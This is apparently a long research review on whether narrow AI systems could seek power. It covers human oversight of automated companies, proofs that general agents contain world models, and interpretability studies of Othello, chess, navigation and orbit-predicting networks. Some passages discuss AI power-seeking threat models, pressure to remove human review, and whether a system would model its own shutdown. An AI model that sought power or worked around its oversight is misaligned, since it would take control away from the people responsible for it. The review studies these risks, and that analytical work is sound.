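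Suppose the automated company needs nine hours to prepare a plan and a manager needs one hour to review it. Removing the review saves only 10% of the time. If the software becomes a hundred times faster, preparation takes about five minutes and the review still takes an hour. Removing the review would then make the company about twelve times faster, so the reward for removing the manager grows as the software improves.

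Human checks can also make results worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes just a wrong click.

Unlike chess, though, running a company has no agreed definition of winning. Drexler argues that human oversight adds value in design work because finding out what people want is part of the job. He also argues that people slow a process down when they take part in it, but need not when they guide or monitor it from outside. He makes this second argument about basic AI research, however, and says that applications that act in the world raise different concerns. For a company, monitoring after the fact may come too late.

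For strategic decisions, he also suggests that people can approve in advance a strategy that includes very fast responses, as US nuclear strategy does. This gives them control over the strategy without slowing it down, but they no longer judge each action as it happens.

### Danger without generality

A machine can do harm without planning or strategic awareness of its own, because people can supply both. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had no goals or understanding of power, and its makers did the strategic thinking. A far more capable system could do much greater harm in the same way. Some therefore argue that a catastrophe requires only that people and machines together have advanced abilities, planning and strategic awareness.

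Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an opinion piece, applies this thinking to narrow systems. A malicious expert could use a model that is strong in biology to develop a new weapon, even if the model was mediocre at everything else. Narrow systems could also support large-scale cyberattacks. The article doesn't estimate how likely either is. Both examples concern misuse, which calls for measures such as controls on who can use a model. The article also mentions harms that need no malicious user, such as translators losing work and OpenAI's GPT-4o model flattering its users, but none of its examples shows that narrow systems would seek power themselves.

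Transformer treats loss of control as a danger that requires general AI. Carlsmith disagrees. He thinks a system that plans and has strategic awareness could pose this danger even if it excels in only one field, such as hacking, virus design or control of automated weapons.

New skills can also change which plans are worth considering. Carlsmith's example is Bob, who becomes more likely to consider stealing from bank accounts once he learns to hack into them. A specialized system that seemed harmless because it had no way of gaining power might no longer be so after an upgrade within its own field.

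### The factual questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on questions that proofs and experiments can help answer:

1. How much of the world must a system model to do its task well? Carlsmith's argument from usefulness is stronger if good performance requires a broad model, and one theorem addresses this for agents that can reach many different goals.
2. Do networks trained on a single domain form a model of it, and does that model extend any further?
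3. Do networks learn to plan when nobody has given them a search procedure?
4. Can developers train strong specialists on narrow data alone? If so, they have an alternative to starting from a general model.
5. How much of a general model's knowledge and ability remains after narrow fine-tuning?
6. Does a specialised model know that it is an AI and whether someone is testing it, and can developers prevent this by filtering its training data?
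7. Does reinforcement learning in one domain build reasoning and planning skills that work in others?
8. Can narrow fine-tuning change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks?
9. Can pruning, distillation or unlearning make a general model narrow? Drexler's proposal to extract skills from broad systems depends on methods of this kind.

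## How much of the world an agent must model to do its task

Long before modern AI, researchers disagreed about whether good performance requires a model of the world. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, as *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) puts it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took nearly the opposite view in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal model of its surroundings.

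Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider the old theorem weaker than its wording suggests. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a certain kind of controller always does the same thing in the same situation. A controller that did the same thing in *every* situation would also meet this condition, and it is hard to see how such a controller would be a model of anything. The paper proves a different result, about agents that can reach many different goals.

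"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) traces it through uses that include learned simulators and video generators. Richens and colleagues mean a predictive model that estimates, for each state of the environment and each action, how likely each next state is. Information that only tracks the current state doesn't count.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

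The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state has some probability *P* of leading to a given next state. These probabilities don't change over time, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions.

The simplest goal is to reach one of a chosen set of states, either at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include taking a particular action. It can consist of a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine by completing a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

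The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent reaches a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must reach it at least 60% of the time. This must hold for every goal up to depth *n*. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's design or training, except that it doesn't choose its actions at random.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

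The proof is a method for extracting the model by giving the agent goals and watching its first action. Suppose someone wants to know how likely a machine is to restart when the robot presses its reset button. They ask the robot to either flip the green switch and then see the machine restart at most *k* times in 25 attempts, or flip the red switch and then see it restart more than *k* times. The robot can't do both, so its choice of switch shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

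The questioner then repeats the goal with increasing values of *k*. "More than *k*" is usually the better bet when *k* is low, and "at most *k*" when *k* is close to 25. A perfect robot changes from red to green when *k* reaches the median number of restarts. If that happens at *k* = 10, the probability of a restart is about 10 in 25, or 0.4. The questioner can build a complete model of the environment by doing this for every combination of state, action and next state, without looking inside the robot.

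Imperfect robots give less precise estimates. With δ = 0.5, the robot may take a bet that is only half as likely to succeed as the alternative. If the true probability is 0.4, it might then switch anywhere from *k* = 9 to *k* = 11, which gives an estimate between 0.36 and 0.44. More attempts narrow this range, just as more tosses give a better idea of whether a coin is fair. Each attempt adds two sub-goals (pressing the button and getting the required result) and the switch adds one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51.

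In general, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 51, the limit is 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for one with δ = 0.5. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 has the same limit of 0.10 if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 501.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With *P* = 0.01, *n* = 51 and δ = 0, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. To guarantee an error no larger than a tenth of the probability, the agent would have to handle goals of depth about 19,800. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents, and agents that pursue only shorter goals, can manage with a fairly sparse model of the more common transitions.

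The bound is also only a minimum. Richens and colleagues accept that their method could underestimate the knowledge of an agent that understands its environment well but plans badly.

### Agents that care only about the next step

At depth 1 the bound is trivial. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent pursuing only the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model, even if it performs perfectly. Nobody could work out any of the transition probabilities from its behaviour, even roughly, so the trivial bound is not just a limit of their method.

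Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good whatever the probabilities are, so an observer cannot infer the probabilities from the agent's choices.

This supports part of Drexler's case. A system that transcribes one recording and stops is close to the agent in the second theorem, since its choices don't depend on a chain of later consequences. But the theorem shows only that such an agent doesn't *need* a model that predicts what its actions lead to. It may still need a lot of other knowledge to find the best immediate action, as Drexler's translator does.

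### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. For the most experienced agents, raising the maximum depth from 10 to 200 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.031, and raising it further didn't help.

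All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which often fail completely at a few tasks while doing most of them well.

However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The recovery method used only the agents' choices, so the experiment was a fair test of the method, but it didn't test whether an agent trained without a built-in model would develop one. Evidence on that has to come from other work, such as studies of networks trained on Othello and chess.

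### Random choices, hidden states and fewer goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes several of the original theorem's assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose partly at random. It requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flips a coin on every either-or goal achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about a world model. The bound is also looser. With *P* = 0.5 and 25 attempts, it is about 0.18 for a perfect agent, compared with 0.10 in the original theorem.

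Another extension, by Cifuentes, does not require the agent to be as general. The original proof uses goals that a huge number of sequences can satisfy. For example, 10 restarts can fall anywhere among 25 attempts. Cifuentes's proof needs only goals with two acceptable sequences, such as "three restarts in a row, or else seven failures in a row". The error shrinks in proportion to log *n* / *n*, faster than in the original bound.

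The number of goals needed is therefore small compared with all the goals one could set, but not compared with the number in an ordinary job. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, notes that the number of test goals in the original proof grows with the number of attempts, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For 25 attempts in the 20-state environment, this is about 50,000 goals, which together cover every possible transition. An agent that could reach them all would be specialized only in that its environment was small.

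Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't fully see which state they are in. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The test goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all 25 attempts, and it needs to know the probabilities only for its first choice. It may reach the goal without noticing. This works because the goals refer to the true states. If they refer instead to what the agent observes, the result can fail, since an agent that always sees the same thing has no use for the hidden probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which parts of the environment an agent would have to model in that case. The question matters for real specialized systems because developers can usually score a system only on what they can measure.

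Nayebi treats hidden states differently, by considering an agent that must predict the results of various tests and do well on average rather than on every one. Such an agent has to remember enough of its past to tell apart situations in which the tests would turn out differently. What it must represent depends on which tests it faces, and Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that are "never tested by the goals".

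### Agents with one fixed goal

All these results concern agents that pursue many goals or face many tests. Many specialist systems, such as AlphaGo, have only one goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate that the behaviour of an agent that perfectly maximises one fixed reward contains exactly *s* log₂ *m* bits of information about its environment, where *s* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. There are *m*ˢ ways to assign one action to each state, and Harwood and colleagues prove that each is the best one in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which is best therefore leaves only 1/*m*ˢ of the possible environments.

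In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a 20-entry list of the best action in each state contains about 46 bits. A complete model of the same environment would have to specify 1,900 independent probabilities. So an agent with one goal has to reflect something about its world, but only enough to pick the best action in each state.

The calculation assumes a perfect agent that has no memory, sees the true state and never acts at random. It also measures what an observer could infer about the environment, not what the agent stores. A real system with one goal may learn far more than the minimum. MuZero learned a predictive model of each game while pursuing only the score, but its designers had built it to learn such a model.

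### Narrow goals and narrow environments

People who call a system's task "narrow" may mean that it has a narrow goal or a narrow environment. The theorems suggest that the environment matters more for how much the system must model.

A board game is a narrow environment. The theorem's reasoning implies that a Go program able to steer the game towards any requested sequence of positions would need a model of how each move, and the opponent's reply, changes the board. It would have to predict the opponent's play, but it would not need to know that the opponent is a person with a job and a family. Adding more goals on the same board would require a more accurate model, but the model still would not need to cover anything outside the game.

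A system that ran a company well for years would probably need a model of people and how they respond to its decisions, even if its only goal were to maximise profit. Customers can leave, employees can resign, competitors can cut their prices and regulators can step in.

That last step is an inference that none of the theorems proves. Profit is a single fixed goal, so only the much weaker result by Harwood and colleagues comes close to covering it. The inference is plausible because running a company involves many smaller goals, such as hiring an engineer, winning back a customer or entering a new market. A system that could pursue whichever of these the situation required would be similar to the agents Richens and colleagues describe. Companies also operate in changing conditions. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt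 to enough changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model of it. They argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in an unchanging environment.

Even in a wide environment, an agent's model may have gaps. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents that are competent with only some combinations of states and actions. Such an agent must model those combinations, but the theorem doesn't require it to model the rest. For example, a robot arm that can pick up any uncovered block must model what happens when it picks one up, but not what happens when it reaches for a block across the room.

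They also found that a smaller model can be more useful for planning. In a simulated task, a robot had to move three blocks close together by searching through outcomes that a language model predicted. When the search considered every action, it found no successful plan within its limit of four simulations. When it considered only actions that the language model judged possible, it succeeded after 2.75 simulations on average. There were only four runs, but the result fits Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that specialists can plan efficiently by exploiting the structure of their task. However, the same general language model made the predictions in both cases, so narrowing the search did not narrow the knowledge behind it.

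A model can also include people without representing much about them. A warehouse robot may need to predict that a worker in its path will step aside nine times out of ten, but it can treat the worker as a moving obstacle, without representing what the worker wants or who is in charge of the building. The theorems don't specify how finely an environment divides into states, so a model that "includes people" could represent anything from how often a worker steps aside to the details of office politics.

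### From a world model to strategic awareness

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. A gigantic table listing the right first action for every goal would contain all the information the method extracts, but an agent using it would only look up answers. No realistic system could store such a table for a complicated environment, which is a reason to expect something more compact, but not necessarily planning. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires a system to plan with its model. Finding out whether trained networks do this requires experiments on their internal workings, such as those on look-ahead in game-playing networks.

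The theorem is still useful to people who worry about power-seeking, because an accurate model can serve goals that nobody trained the agent to pursue. Richens and colleagues note that such a model contains enough information, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective in the same environment. If a system running a company had a good model of its suppliers, customers and regulators, that model would also help it gain power over them.

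A system that runs a company would deal with market power every day, but its work might never depend on what happens when someone tries to shut it down. In that case, by Nayebi's argument, nothing in the task would force it to model shutdown. The theorem that Richens and colleagues proved doesn't cover permanent shutdown either, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent that has been switched off for good can't leave that state. These results therefore give more reason to expect knowledge of commercial power than knowledge of shutdown. However, they set only a minimum on what an agent must model, and one built on a language model may know about both from its pretraining.

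## World models found in networks trained on a single domain

A theorem can set a minimum on what an agent must model, but it can't show what a trained network has learned. Researchers study this by training networks on a single game or task whose true state they can calculate, then looking for that state in the networks' internal activity. In this work, "world model" usually means information about the current state, such as which piece is on which square, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns predictive models.

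### A network that never saw a board

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal and colleagues, 2021) proposed using chess to test whether language models track state, because a list of moves determines the exact position. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello instead, which has simpler rules but still far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

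Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so the move that placed it doesn't reveal its current colour.

Othello-GPT is a network with eight layers and about 25 million weights. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million lists of random legal moves, with each move given as a label for one of the 60 playable squares. Nothing in the data indicated which squares were neighbours, or even that there was a board. The network was trained only to predict the next move. Because the moves were random, the best prediction gave every legal move the same probability, and learning to win would not have improved the network's predictions.

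The network learned to pick a legal move more than 99% of the time. It is less reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58.

### Reading and editing the board

After each layer, Othello-GPT's activity at a given move is a list of 512 numbers. A linear probe for one square has three lists of weights, one for each possible state of the square. For each list, the probe multiplies the 512 numbers by the matching weights and adds up the results. It then chooses the state with the highest total.

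*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first linear probes, which labelled squares as black, white or empty, got more than 20% of them wrong. More complex probes, themselves small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a complex probe may compute the board state itself instead of extracting it from the network being probed.

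Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. According to Singh and colleagues, linear probes were then more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

These labels suit the task better because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players: trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of your own. A network that represents the board this way can use the same calculation on every turn. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so a probe that labels discs black would have to combine whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum does badly.

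To find out whether the network actually uses this board, researchers edit the activity. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, chose an occupied square and decided to empty it or change its owner. They used only edits that produced a possible board with a different set of legal moves. At every layer, they then replaced the activity *h* with

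*h* + *α* *w* / ‖*w*‖,

where *w* is the probe's list of weights for the desired label and *α* sets the strength of the edit. If the network uses its internal board, its predictions should now fit the edited board rather than the moves it received. They did. In 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrongly included or wrongly omitted moves was close to zero, even when Lee and colleagues edited several squares at once. They tried many edit strengths for each position, so this is close to a best case.

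The network seems to work out the legal moves from the board using many local rules. Singh and colleagues found that short rules accurately describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. A typical rule might be "this square is empty, the next one is theirs and the one after that is mine". They also switched off the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of that move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore affect the network's predictions, but other mechanisms must also contribute.

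The result holds for several model designs. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

### Chess, poker and mixed rules

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network to predict the next character in records of real chess games. Linear probes could read the board from the network's activity, and editing this internal board changed its play. Unlike random Othello games, real games contain information about the players, and the network's activity also contained an estimate of their skill. This estimate helps with prediction because strong and weak players choose different moves. Adding the direction that represented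 skill to the network's activity made it win up to 2.6 times as often.

Poker is harder because players can't see each other's cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than two million simulated hands. They then tried to use the model's activity to predict the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, and the hand's chance of winning. A linear probe identified the rank about 80% of the time, and a more complex probe about 98%. Predictions of the chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, accounting for about a third of the variation.

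This is weaker evidence than the Othello work. A hand's rank follows from cards in the input, so a complex probe might calculate the rank itself. A comparison with an untrained network would help settle this, but Kamel and colleagues don't report one.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) examines what happens when one network learns two sets of rules. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles the labels of the squares.

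The networks didn't build a separate model for each game. A probe trained on one game could edit the internal board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe. With the scrambled labels, the two internal boards were almost identical after a single rotation of the activity.

When a list of moves was legal in two games but would lead to a different board in each, a small circuit in the network's middle layers determined which game's rules it applied. Chawla and colleagues measured how the network divided its probability among moves legal in only one of the two games. Normally, 48% went to moves legal only in standard Othello. Pushing the circuit one way raised this to 68%, and pushing it the other way cut it to 1%.

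The networks didn't always keep track of both possibilities. Games from the variant where discs disappear almost never follow the standard rules for more than about 12 moves. When they did, the network settled on standard Othello, and probes read the variant's board with only 67% accuracy, compared with 99% for the standard board. The experiments covered only pairs of small games and one size of network, so they may not show how a model trained on text from thousands of fields organises its knowledge.

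### Good routes from a bad map

A network can perform very well without a coherent model of its domain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 played on a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows. Because a disc can go in any column that isn't full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

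A test for more than legal moves used networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". Separate networks learned from the shortest routes, from the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and from random walks. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places it hadn't seen together.

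Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter tests, which they call compression and distinction. Compression requires a network to accept the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Distinction requires it to accept different continuations after routes that lead to different places. All the networks did poorly on compression, and only the one trained on random walks did well on distinction.

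They also tried to draw the street map that each network's routes implied. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. Random errors didn't explain this, because adding errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk network and found an accurate map. They could reliably read the network's current position at 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the position represented in the network to an intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test this way, the network then chose the correct turn from the new location in more than half of the trials.

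The network made impossible turns because it represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their signals overlap. On long routes far from the destination, which are rare in the training data, the signal for the current position weakens and the signal for another intersection can override it. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, but it raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, so much of the problem remained.

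However, this defence applies only to the network trained on random walks. The first three rows of results in the table come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last comes from Beckmann and colleagues. The detour test replaces 10% of the network's turns with the legal turns it ranks lowest.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
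| Share of true differences detected | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 10% detours | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |

The networks trained on efficient routes did poorly on the tests, and their internal maps were inaccurate. They did represent the direction of the destination, which may be enough to follow familiar kinds of route. The random-walk network was trained on about three times as many routes as the one with altered street lengths, so the type of route may not explain the whole difference.

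Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Tests on familiar data can also miss weaknesses in a network trained to output the board directly. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained networks this way on ten million human chess games. As the networks grew, their results on new human games soon levelled off, but tests on random legal games continued to show differences between them.

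This matters for specialists because most of them learn from purposeful behaviour, such as drivers' routes or good players' moves. Such data cover a small part of what could happen, so a network can predict them well with an incomplete model.

### A law of gravity that made no sense

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether networks use the structure of their domain when they learn something new. Their test is called an inductive bias probe, after the tendency of a learning system to generalise in some ways rather than others. Despite its name, it doesn't read a network's activity. For Othello, it works as follows:

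1. The researchers choose the world model they want to test for. It must assign a state to every input, and in Othello the state is the board that results from a list of moves.
2. They give each board a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small set of training examples. Lists of moves that lead to the same board always have the same label.
3. They fine-tune the network on these examples and record its predictions for new lists of moves.
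4. They repeat this with many random labellings, starting from the original network each time.
5. They compare the predictions. If the network generalises by board, two lists that lead to the same board should nearly always receive the same prediction. Lists that lead to different boards should often receive different ones.

The labels are random, so the labels of new boards can't be predicted. The test measures only which inputs the network treats as alike.

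Training on Othello gave a transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT, no advantage. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.71 for an untrained network, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84. Four other types of network improved on the first measure with training but got worse on the second.

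The trained networks tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one.

These results are compatible with the editing experiments, which tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict moves, the task it was trained on. A network can use such a board for its original task without relying on it when it learns a new one.

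The best-known result concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where planets would go were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (*R*² measures how well predictions fit the facts, and 1 is a perfect fit). Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

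where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the network had learned this law, a little further training should have been enough for it to output the force. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to do so, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the answers. They did this for five groups of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

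### From Kepler to Newton

The failure depended partly on how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies three design choices that matter.

The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. Nothing in this encoding indicated that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001, so the network had to learn the layout of space from examples, and it did so only roughly. Inside the network, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds of points. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a rough layout. Using fewer tokens, or giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, solves this problem.

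When positions are represented as ordinary numbers, small errors can also build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to recover from errors.

But a network that could use the previous 100 positions learned something closer to Johannes Kepler's earlier account of orbits as ellipses than to Newton's law. Linear probes could read the shape of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. When the network could use only the last two positions, the probes could read the force with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with about 0.9.

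The reason is that, over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*) Δ*t*²,

where *x* is position and *a* is the acceleration caused by gravity. A network that receives the last two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, so it needs to work that out. A network that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

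The ellipse-fitting network also predicted more accurately over long periods. So optimising for accurate predictions doesn't necessarily lead to the most basic law, and here it favoured a good description of the orbits. Liu and colleagues studied one planet and one time step, a simpler case than Vafa and colleagues had studied. They relied on probes, which showed that the force is present in the network's activity, but not that the network would use it for a new task.

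### Why networks learn more than the next step needs

If Othello-GPT only has to predict the next move, it is puzzling that it tracks squares that don't affect which moves are legal. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by dividing the training signal into three parts:

- **Direct learning** strengthens information that helps to predict the next token.
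- **Pre-caching** strengthens information that doesn't help yet but that the network uses when predicting later tokens.
- **Circuit sharing** happens because the network uses the same weights at every position. A calculation that is useful at move 30 may therefore also run at move 10, where it has no immediate use.

The researchers proved that direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing add up to the whole training signal. They also measured how much each contributed to Othello-GPT's internal board. For squares that didn't affect the next legal moves, the contribution of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped. The network therefore learned these squares too, though less well than the others.

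This helps reconcile the Othello findings. The network learns the whole board, as the probes suggest, but it best learns the parts that determine legal moves, which fits its tendency to group boards with the same legal moves.

It also gives limited support to Carlsmith's idea that useful abilities can appear as by-products, since training on a narrow task can produce information that has no immediate use. But all three parts of the signal come from errors in predicting the training data, so there is no systematic reason for a network to develop information that would never help predict any of that data.

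### Whether anything from outside the domain gets in

Researchers found representations of boards, hands of cards, streets, orbits and forces in these networks. None of the studies reports a network that learned about something unrelated to its training data, such as computers, companies or its own situation.

The chess network learned to estimate players' skill, which doesn't appear on the board but affects the moves in the data. Similarly, a network trained on a bank's lending decisions might learn how cautious each loan officer is, even if the records never mention it. So a narrowly trained network can learn about whatever shaped its data, including the people who produced that data.

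The lack of wider findings is only weak evidence that nothing else was there, because a probe can detect only what researchers train it to look for. A better reason to think Othello-GPT contained nothing else is that a program generated its training games by choosing random legal moves, so the games contain no information about people, power or off switches. Drexler's argument from missing information applies well to a network like this, but less well to a specialist trained on records of human activity, even one trained from scratch.

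## Planning found inside networks trained to play games

A network can keep track of a game without planning its moves. AlphaGo and MuZero plan because their designers gave them a search procedure. Researchers have since looked for planning inside networks that have no such procedure, mainly in chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied only its policy network, which gives each legal move a probability. The network runs once per position, so any look-ahead has to happen inside it. Even without search, the network is rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

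To find positions in which look-ahead would matter, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to take it, and White checkmates with a rook. They count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third. A network that looks ahead should represent the third move while it is choosing the first.

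Leela's network has separate activity for each of the 64 squares, which makes this testable. The researchers altered each position slightly, for example by removing one piece, to change the network's preferred move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activity at one square with that square's activity from the altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer, at the square where the third move would land, had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most sensitive square had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to 37%.

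They also found one route this information takes to the first move. One attention head, a part of the network that carries information between squares, often carries it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Switching off that connection, one of about 1.5 million, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a cut from 50% to 18% or lower. Switching off the same head's other 4,095 connections together did much less.

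A probe trained on the chess network Leela predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network. The test used only positions that had a single best line and that Leela had solved, so the 92% figure doesn't describe its play in general.

This network learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version of Leela had carried out, so its training involved look-ahead even though nobody built look-ahead into the network itself. The finding therefore fits Arbital's suggestion that a system trained to imitate a planner may come to plan internally. It is weaker evidence about networks that have no planner to imitate.

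### Longer lines and different positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Both affected the network's choice of first move. Probes identified the seventh move's square with low accuracy, but still did better than in an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

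The behaviour also depended heavily on the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square. It mattered much less when all three moves landed on different squares. It was more important in positions that led to checkmate, while another head was more active in other positions. But the first head responded to the same pattern of captures whether it came early or late in the sequence of moves, so the network seems to reuse some of the same components for later moves.

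Cruz tested whether the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the activity at the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if the choice depends partly on where each line leads.

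### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

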